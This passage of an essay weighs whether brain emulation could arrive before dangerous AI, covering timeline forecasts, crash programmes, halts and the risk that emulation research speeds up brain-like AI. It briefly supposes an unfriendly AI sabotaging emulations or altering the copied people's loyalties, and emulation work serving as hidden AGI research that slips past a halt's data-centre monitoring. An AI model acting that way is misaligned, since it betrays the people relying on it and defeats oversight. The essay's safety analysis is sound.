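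The survey also suggests that emulation from a preserved brain might not work at all. Suppose scientists have a detailed map of one animal's brain but recordings of brain activity only from other members of its species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the scientists could, in theory, make an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. This rose to 62% if they had also recorded that animal's cells. Complete recordings of a human brain may never be possible, so the 40% estimate seems closer to the human case.

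### When might dangerous AI arrive?

Zvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that AI forecasts are hard to compare because they describe different events. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could arrive years before an AI that can do every office job.

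The table below compares forecasts from 2026. The panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave their forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026). The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes Patel's own forecast, and Zvi (2026) reports Paul Christiano's in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

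| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | AI outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
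| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | One in three within a year |

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, while the danger also depends on its goals and whether people can control it. However, an AI could threaten human survival without being able to do every office job cheaply, so dangerous AI could arrive before the event the panel was forecasting.

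The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These forecasts may be too slow. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

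Patel changed position later in the year, mainly because of progress in mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster recalls arguing for a year and a half that the models' weak ability to learn was limiting their usefulness. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research is similar, because persistence finds many improvements that people have missed. In *As AI bubble talk grows*, Buntz quotes Patel's view that AI may be only "a couple of years away" from matching the best human AI researchers, and possibly only months.

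METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion* quotes METR's guess that AI's own contribution to research caused about 80% of the acceleration. The finding covers one company, outsiders can't check much of the data, and METR didn't predict when dangerous AI would arrive. The article also summarises reasons to expect the acceleration to fade, such as evidence that each new improvement in AI takes more resources than the last.

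Individual forecasters also change their estimates. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), Kokotajlo and a colleague moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A difference of two or three years is therefore too small to rely on, but the gap between 2030 and the late 2040s is much larger.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds "essentially no overlap" between the dates for AGI and human emulation. That is fair if Patel or Kokotajlo is right, but too strong given the panel's forecast. If Schons's optimistic date came true, the panel's figures would leave about a 60% chance that emulation came before AGI. With the neuroscientists' later dates, there is only about a 10% chance that emulation arrives both before AGI and before 2100. This rough calculation treats the two technologies as independent,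 but AGI would speed up neuroscience, so many of the futures with early emulation are probably ones in which AGI came first. The true chance of emulation coming first is therefore likely to be lower.

### Does emulation need less theory?

The older case for expecting emulation first was that it needs engineering and data but no theory of intelligence. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of emulated minds, quotes Sandberg's argument that if researchers scan a brain's structure and model its physiology faithfully enough, higher functions such as thought should follow without anyone designing them. AI researchers seemed to need an unknown number of discoveries about how intelligence works, while emulation researchers could list the tools they lacked and watch microscopes and computers improve.

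One argument that emulation could arrive first was that it wouldn't require a theory of intelligence. Trained AI models greatly weakened this argument, because their makers don't need such a theory either. Engineers choose a network design and a training goal, and a computer then adjusts the network's internal numbers until it performs well. The result can be very capable even though nobody fully understands how it works.

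Training data for language models were also far easier to get. People had already put enormous amounts of writing online, while researchers have to collect brain data with microscopes and electrodes. Customers would pay for an imperfect language model, so each generation helped to fund the next, but a nearly correct emulation may be useless. The 2026 memo estimates that the world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, and only tens of millions of dollars on emulation itself.

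The argument also overstated how little theory emulation needs, since engineers would still have to discover the brain's rules for learning.

According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI*, in 2024 Hanson still expected emulations to arrive before other cheap AGI. His view would be easier to defend if trained models stopped improving because they lacked something that brains have. The most obvious candidate used to be the ability to learn on the job, which Patel had long complained that models lack. But learning is also the brain function that neuroscientists are furthest from copying, so emulation might stall for a related reason.

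### Could a crash programme win the race?

A government could probably afford to build a human emulation much faster than researchers are now trying to. By the 2026 memo's figures, scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would cost roughly $100 billion, but light microscopes might do it for far less. Using the best current method for mapping expanded tissue, one light microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Other light microscopes already work 56 times faster, but their resolution is still too low to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine the two methods, 16,000 microscopes could finish in a year for about $4 billion.

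The programme would also need experiments to find the learning rules. For each measurement, technicians would grow a neuron, stimulate it, preserve it after a set time and examine its molecules. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and that 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, because nobody has tried to find the full rules for even one type of neuron. At the upper figure, the scan and the experiments together would cost about a tenth of annual global spending on AI research.

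Time is a bigger problem than money. The field is so small that it couldn't spend billions well until it had trained more scientists and built more laboratories. Manufacturers currently make only a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year. And if a project scanned a whole brain and then discovered that it needed to record another molecule, it would have to start again with a different brain. The memo therefore predicts that a billion-dollar investment would have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

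If a crash programme could halve the time in Schons's optimistic estimate, the first human emulation would arrive in about 2037. That is before Erdil's median date for full automation and well before the panel's median for AGI, but too late if Patel is right. The programme therefore makes most sense to someone who expects AI to progress slowly, but that person also has less reason to hurry and may reasonably prefer to spend the money on making AI safe.

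A smaller programme could still be worthwhile as a test. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that a project to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons would probably cost a few hundred million dollars at most. It would show which data improve the models. If a serious attempt failed, there would be little reason to spend billions on a human brain.

### Could a halt to AI development buy enough time?

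A halt to AGI development would help emulation most if it lasted for decades. If the halt has a constant risk h of collapsing each month, the chance that it lasts T months is exp(−hT). If emulation needs another 20 years without AGI, h must be about 0.3% a month for the halt to have an even chance of lasting that long. Few international agreements on a valuable technology have been that stable, and this one would have to survive many changes of government.

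If AGI already exists when the halt begins, emulation might take only a year or so, because the AI could do much of the intellectual work. The 2026 memo uses this case to ask whether investing in emulation beforehand would help. Suppose the investment makes emulation arrive D months sooner. That matters only if the halt would have collapsed during those D months. For a small D, the chance of this is roughly

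hD × exp(−hT).

If h is very low, the halt would probably have lasted long enough anyway. If h is very high, it would probably collapse before the emulation was ready in either case. The gain is greatest in between, when h = 1/T, which means that the expected length of the halt equals the time needed to build an emulation. The maximum gain is

D/(eT),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The memo's author estimates that investing $100 million before AGI would save 0.3 months. If emulation takes 12 months, the gain is at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. At collapse rates of 1% or 30% a month, it falls to about a quarter of one per cent.

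The result depends heavily on the estimate of 0.3 months. The author thinks early investment would save so little because AGI could quickly redo most of the earlier work, and because the slowest step, finding the functional model, needs abilities close to AGI. If researchers could find the learning rules without AGI, they might save several months instead. Saving six months out of 12 could produce a gain as high as 25%. (This figure uses the exact difference, exp(−6h) − exp(−12h), because the short formula isn't accurate for a saving this large.) Early research on learning therefore looks much more valuable than an early scan, if it can succeed.

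By late 2026, some prominent people wanted a slowdown or a ban. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill to ban superintelligence. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and that China rejected the idea. Christiano wants to pause progress on AI algorithms until security and alignment are good enough for it to continue. Such a pause could end long before emulation is ready.

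The terms of a halt would matter as much as its length. Emulations would run on the same chips as AI, so a ban on large data centres would stop both. Governments would need to exempt emulation and check that nobody was using the exempted chips to train AI. They would also have to decide which AI tools neuroscientists could keep using. A ban on all advanced AI would slow emulation, while a ban that let existing systems keep running might speed it up by comparison.

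### Could AI build emulations before it becomes dangerous?

AI could help emulation catch up if it were very good at science for long enough before becoming dangerous. The 2026 memo estimates how long emulation would take once AI had removed every obstacle except the physical work.

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the functional model | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature |
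| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Researchers have to scan the brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour |
| Scan a person | 2–4 months | Technicians have to prepare and image the whole brain |

The steps have to happen mostly in order. A mouse emulation can't test the functional model until that model exists, and nobody should destroy a volunteer's brain before the mouse test succeeds. The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as the very optimistic case, but adds that the work could easily take more than 12.

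Even 12 months seems optimistic. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 of the faster microscopes. The author expects factories to make them while other scientists work on the functional model, but world production would have to grow more than a hundredfold within a year or so. A careful group might also want to test a monkey before a person. A fault in long-term memory could take months to appear, so the project might pass its mouse test and still produce a person who slowly became confused.

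Whether AI would stay safe for that long depends on how quickly it improved after becoming useful for neuroscience. If Erdil's median is right, scientists may have more than a decade of increasingly capable AI before full automation. They could use it to trace neurons, design experiments and run laboratories, and emulation might arrive much sooner than neuroscientists expected in 2024. If Christiano's faster scenario is right, AI may become impossible for people to control only months after it becomes able to help.

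The same AI would probably speed up AI research more than it sped up emulation. AI research consists largely of writing software and running it on computers, work that METR found AI already accelerating at Anthropic. Emulation depends on growing cells, staining tissue and moving it under microscopes. Schons expects AI to help a great deal with some of these steps, but doubts that the gains will multiply across a long series of physical tasks. AI experiments also have a physical limit because they need chips, and a shortage could narrow the difference. But without some restriction on AI research, emulation would usually fall further behind as AI improved.

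In the most favourable case, governments would let AI improve until it could do most of the scientific work, then halt its development before it became dangerous and keep the halt in place for perhaps two years. They would have to recognise the right moment in advance, even though an AI that could work out how the brain learns might also be able to design a better AI. They would also need to trust the AI enough to let it write the emulations' software. If it were already unfriendly, it could sabotage the emulations or alter the copied people's loyalties.

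Even if this worked, the first emulations would belong to whoever controlled the best AI. Before it scanned anyone, that group could do a great deal of scientific work quickly, and perhaps would have a decisive strategic advantage. It might still want emulations because it trusted a particular person more than its AI, but its lead wouldn't come from them.

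## Would work on emulation bring dangerous AI sooner?

Copying a brain requires learning a lot about how brains work, and AI developers could use some of that knowledge. Emulation research might therefore help someone build a powerful neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any person, before anyone finishes an emulation. Funding emulation as a defence against unfriendly AI would then bring that AI closer.

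Salamon raised this problem in a 2011 talk. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. Salamon thought hardware would be hard to speed up, but that more money could help with the other two, especially computational neuroscience. But progress in any of the three also speeds up brain-like AI, and it was an open question whether emulation would gain more. Of everything in the talk, Salamon was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first.

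Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a bleaker account of the workshops that followed that year's Singularity Summit. Everyone there wished emulation could come before AGI, and they were willing to trust an accurate copy of a person. But they expected the neuroscience needed for emulation to produce neuromorphic AI first, which would have neither a human upbringing nor accurate human emotions, and they saw no way to avoid this.

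Bostrom predicted much the same sequence in an article for The Conversation. He thought work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and that an accurate copy would come later still. He considered neuromorphic AI a worse route than designing AI from mathematical principles because its makers, whom he compared to a student copying a classmate's exam answers, could succeed without understanding what they had built.

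That comparison is out of date, because the makers of today's leading AI models don't fully understand them either. Bostrom considered both brute-force methods and neuromorphic AI undesirable for this reason. Neuromorphic AI might still be more dangerous than today's models, but his argument no longer shows that it would be.

### The case against emulation research

The most detailed version of the spillover argument is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026). Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has also published on AI alignment, posted the essay on LessWrong. It mentions a company's funding that became public in June 2026, so it dates from that month or later.

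Benson-Tilsen thinks a true human emulation would probably be worth the risks of creating it, because it could make itself more intelligent and might then stop AI from killing everyone. In Benson-Tilsen's view, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and a project that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range than beyond it.

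This depends on the claim that partial brain emulations have to come first. The essay uses the term broadly, for any software that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, and for the tools and knowledge needed to make it. Even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron would count. Brain research advances gradually, with better data on some animals, cell types and timescales than on others. The existing worm and fly models, which reproduce some behaviour but can't learn, fit that pattern. In theory, a project could skip partial emulations, for example by spending 95% of its time building a scanner that produced no data until it recorded a whole brain.

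The practical plans for emulation all save effort by replacing biological detail with simpler models, and researchers would have to learn how the brain works to find those models. They could do without a theory of how neurons work if a scanner could record every atom in a brain and a computer could simulate them all. A method that could copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, and would probably do so years earlier.

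The next premise is that AI developers could use these partial results. A careful project would emulate a mouse before a person. Benson-Tilsen argues that another team could then take the model of the mouse's cortex, or rebuild it with the same methods, make it many times larger and train it on any tasks they liked. One commenter replied that even if an emulated chimpanzee running at 1,000 times normal speed somehow became superintelligent, it would probably be safer than the successors of today's AI models. But the other team could take only the parts that made the chimpanzee intelligent and train them into something with quite different goals.

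The same commenter pointed out that AI companies are improving their models quickly without brain research. Benson-Tilsen has a good answer. If emulations are to protect the world from AI, they presumably need some ability that the AI of their time lacks. An emulation project has to put that ability into a computer, and it will probably have most of it working before the emulation is complete. Anyone who thinks brain research can't help AI companies therefore has to explain why an emulation could outthink their AI.

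This answer is weaker if the group wants emulations because it trusts them. A copied colleague might be no more capable than an AI but still be worth having because the group knows that person's motives. An AI company would have little reason to steal an emulation for that.

### Could a project keep its results secret?

One large, well-funded project could try to do all the research itself and publish nothing until it had a human emulation. Benson-Tilsen thinks such a project would be very unlikely to avoid leaks for the many years it would need. People change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Even rivals who hear only that a method works can learn that it is worth looking for.

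The project's findings would also have to stay secret if it failed. If the money ran out halfway, its scientists would have to leave without ever using what they had learned. Some would be among the few people in the world who understood the brain's learning rules, and AI companies could afford to pay them very well.

Secrecy would matter less if another company had already worked out how the brain learns but hadn't yet used this to build a dangerous AI, because an emulation project would then have little left to give away. According to the essay, it might make sense in that case to race for a human emulation.

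### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Researchers may never be able to record every neuron in a human brain, so they might fill some gaps by training the model until it behaves correctly. Benson-Tilsen warns that this weakens the main reason for trusting an emulation, which is that it works the way a person does.

For example, engineers might copy a person's wiring accurately but fail to find the brain's rules for learning. They could substitute rules a computer had found by trial and error. The result might match the person for 30 seconds, then slowly become something else as it learned in ways no human brain does. An emulation's usefulness is also easier to test than its likeness to a human, so training will tend to add ability faster than accuracy. And the project would have shown AI developers how to turn an incomplete copy of a brain into a stronger AI.

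The warning applies much more to training a whole network on tasks or general behaviour than to fitting a model of one type of neuron to recordings of real neurons of that type. Fitting the neuron model is just a way of measuring the biology, whereas many different mechanisms could give a whole network the same score.

A project could try to avoid the most dangerous knowledge by copying only the brain's fast electrical signals and leaving out its learning rules. Benson-Tilsen guesses that such a copy, which might stay accurate for only a minute, would be about as useful as a modern language model.

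Anyone who wants to speed up emulation faces a conflict, because the learning rules emulation most needs are probably also what AI developers would most want.

Benson-Tilsen admits that he isn't a neuroscientist, that he formed most of these opinions recently and that he hasn't looked hard for a safer plan. He doesn't condemn neuroscience in general, arguing that ordinary research is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon because most of it isn't trying to reproduce the mechanisms of intelligence in software.

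### Would AI developers want the results?

Some investors are already paying for an attempt to build AI from knowledge of the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (June 2026) reports that Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and Alphabet's investment arm GV also invested. Flourish wants to make AI models that use much less power than large language models. The company says a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information.

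Benson-Tilsen quotes one of Flourish's neuroscientists, who said the company wanted to collect brain data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". Benson-Tilsen describes Astera Neuro as having a similar plan and funding, and argues that companies like these would eagerly adopt any cheaper or more accurate method that an emulation project developed.

Flourish's funding is good evidence that AI developers would use such methods if they could, but much weaker evidence that the methods would lead to better AI, since investors often back ideas that fail. It also doesn't show how much harm a separate emulation project would do. Flourish might make the same discoveries anyway, so that the project would add little, or the project might solve a problem that Flourish was stuck on.

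Some people who work on emulation want its results to spread. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, describes emulations as a tool for studying the computational solutions that nature has found, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Schons took up the subject hoping to make AI safer, but is now less certain that emulation would do so because AI is advancing so fast. An earlier essay, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, points out that teams differ in how much accuracy they want. Some try to reproduce real neurons closely, while others want to calculate with groups of simulated neurons and may not care whether each one is realistic. A model developed by the first kind of team could be useful to the second.

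### How much has neuroscience helped AI so far?

So far, neuroscience seems to have contributed little to modern AI. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* classifies 20 major ideas in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. Only two had a strong link: the original idea of a neural network, and convolutional networks, which are often used to process images. Five had a weak link. The other 13 had none, including backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's connections, and the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

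AI researchers sometimes developed a method before neuroscientists found something similar in the brain. Temporal-difference learning, a method of learning by comparing successive predictions of reward, was nearly a decade old when a 1997 study found that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way.

The memo uses this history to estimate how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI. Let f be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, N the annual spending on relevant neuroscience, I the investment and T the number of years until AGI. Neuroscience then accounts for fT years of progress. The investment pays for a fraction I/(NT) of the neuroscience done in that time, so it brings AGI forward by

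fT × I/(NT) = f × I/N years.

The number of years until AGI cancels out. The memo's central estimates are 3% for f and 7% for I/N, which give 0.0021 years, or about 18 hours. If both are 10%, the result is about four days.

The weakest step is treating money spent on emulation as average neuroscience funding. Most neuroscientists aren't trying to make a computer learn as a brain does, but an emulation project would have to. Benson-Tilsen also attributes the poor historical record to neuroscientists not yet understanding enough of the brain for AI developers to borrow much. If so, the record is weak evidence about a project that succeeded.

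The memo partly accounts for this with a scenario in which neuroscience has a 20% chance each decade of producing a breakthrough that brings AI forward by five years. That saves an average of one year per decade, so f rises to 10% and the $100 million investment brings AGI forward by two or three days. But this still assumes that every dollar spent on relevant neuroscience is equally likely to produce the breakthrough. If the investment had a 1% chance of producing it by itself, the expected speedup would be 18 days, and if the chance were 5%, it would be three months.

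A 5% chance seems too high for $100 million, which might not pay for nearly enough experiments to find the learning rules. For a programme of that size, an expected acceleration of days or at most a few weeks seems reasonable. If the memo's formula still held for a $10 billion crash programme, it would give an acceleration of about 11 weeks, even with emulation money treated as average. So a crash programme, which is the most likely to make emulation come first, would also be the most likely to speed up AI.

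### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

Mapping the brain's wiring may be much safer than working out how it learns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for such mapping in a 2023 post, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, and defended it in comments on Benson-Tilsen's essay. Byrnes agrees, without much confidence, that a project to emulate a human brain would probably do harm, but he thinks some of the research involved would do more good than harm.

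Byrnes bases his argument on a distinction between two parts of the brain. He thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, and anyone who understood it might be able to build AGI. The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains people's innate drives, including those behind loneliness and compassion. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons that each do a different job. Understanding them might show how to give a brain-like AI humane motives, but would do little to make it more capable.

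Neuroscientists now study about ten of these groups carefully each year, so studying them all would take centuries. A complete wiring map wouldn't explain what any group does, but it would help researchers decide which ones to study first. Byrnes hopes for a basic map of a human brain by about 2040 or 2050, which he thinks would still be useful if AGI hadn't arrived by then.

The same map would reveal little about how the cortex learns. Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and because its circuits are fairly uniform, a map of the whole brain would mostly show more of what they have already seen in small samples. The map also wouldn't show how the connections change. Byrnes doubts that anyone could avoid this problem by copying the cortex in detail without understanding it. He notes that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game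 *Pong* at normal speed by simulating every transistor.

Benson-Tilsen is less confident that the map would be harmless. It would probably make a partial emulation easier to build, and the human cortex might contain useful features that the mouse cortex lacks. People have often claimed that their research would help safety far more than it made AI more powerful, and they and their funders have often been wrong. Benson-Tilsen compares the choice to buying from a used-car lot that probably has a good car, but where the buyer can't tell which one it is.

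Byrnes replies that this is a reason to examine each proposal carefully, not to reject them all. His own proposal also differs from many earlier ones because it involves research on compassion, which nobody needs to understand to build AGI. That research may never happen unless people who care about safety do it deliberately. If a discovery is necessary for AGI, however, somebody will make it before AGI arrives, so publishing it early only saves AI developers time.

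Much of the disagreement is about how long AGI can be delayed. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not over 20 years away, and hopes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it further. On that view, even a small acceleration is harmful. For instance, a 0.1% better chance of solving alignment would not justify losing two years of a 30-year pause. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably arrive within 20 years, and doubts that governments will ever stop researchers from experimenting with small models and publishing what they find. If governments can't, people will need to know how to make AGI safe, and that research may take decades.

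Byrnes makes a good case for studying the parts of the brain behind human motives, but his argument gives little support to the plan to get emulation first. He considers brain mapping the safest work, but the missing learning rules hold emulation back more than the lack of a map does.

His argument also applies less well to recordings of living brains. An AI developer might train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity, much as companies now train models to reproduce text, without anyone working out the brain's algorithm. Another commenter on the essay expects such large models to imitate people for short periods, and thinks extracting general principles from them would be fairly hard. Benson-Tilsen considers research based on wiring maps somewhat safer than this approach.

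### How much spillover would be too much?

Whether emulation research is worth the risk depends partly on how much it raises the chance that emulation comes first, compared with how much it raises the chance that neuromorphic AI does. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 50% if de novo AI comes first, 60% if neuromorphic AI does and 37% if emulation does. The 37% comes from the earlier example of two transitions.

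Now suppose that new funding makes emulation two percentage points more likely to come first and neuromorphic AI three points more likely, while de novo AI becomes five points less likely. The change in total risk is

0.02 × (0.37 − 0.50) + 0.03 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.0004.

Total risk rises by 0.04 percentage points, so the funding does slightly more harm than good. If the same five points were split evenly between emulation and neuromorphic AI, total risk would fall by 0.075 points. At these risk levels, the funding leaves total risk unchanged when it adds 1.3 points to neuromorphic AI's chances for every point it adds to emulation's.

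The table shows how this limit changes with the other risks when the risk from de novo AI is held at 50%. Above the limit, the funding does harm.

| Risk if neuromorphic AI comes first | Emulation risk 30% | Emulation risk 37% | Emulation risk 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Nobody knows any of these inputs. The essay gives reasons to expect neuromorphic AI to gain more than emulation, because useful partial results come before a complete copy. But neuromorphic AI would also have to arrive before de novo AI, which already has far more money and researchers. If AI matches the best human experts by 2030, an emulation project started now would probably not change which technology came first.

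It isn't clear that neuromorphic AI would be more dangerous than de novo AI. It might have powerful learning abilities without human motives, as people at the 2011 workshops feared, whereas language models at least know a great deal about human values, though they may not share them. But if Byrnes's research succeeded, it might be easier to give humane motives to a brain-like AI than to other kinds. If the two were equally risky, switching from one to the other wouldn't add risk, and any funding that made emulation more likely to come first would lower the total risk.

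The calculation also ignores dates. Research that brings dangerous AI forward leaves less time to prepare for it, even if the order of arrival stays the same. If each lost year adds one percentage point to the risk, an acceleration of 27 days would cancel the 0.075-point benefit from the even split. A $100 million programme would probably speed up AI by less than that, but it is hard to see how so small a programme could change the order of arrival by five percentage points. A $10 billion programme might, and the 11 weeks it could take off the time until AGI would add about 0.2 points of risk, nearly three times the benefit. (This counts some of the harm twice, since part of the acceleration would come from neuromorphic AI arriving first.)

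Funding is most likely to change whether emulation or AI comes first when the two would otherwise arrive at about the same time. *Superintelligence 27* lists this as one of the conditions under which Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense. At present, it would probably be met only if AI development slowed sharply or stopped.

Spillover could do the most damage during a halt. Governments could enforce a halt by watching large data centres, but they might not notice a new algorithm that ran on far fewer chips. Benson-Tilsen argues that emulation research would then amount to a hidden form of AGI research and weaken the halt. Governments that wanted emulation to continue would have to control what its scientists published as well as which computers they used. They could allow brain mapping and forbid work on the brain's learning rules, but emulation needs those rules too.
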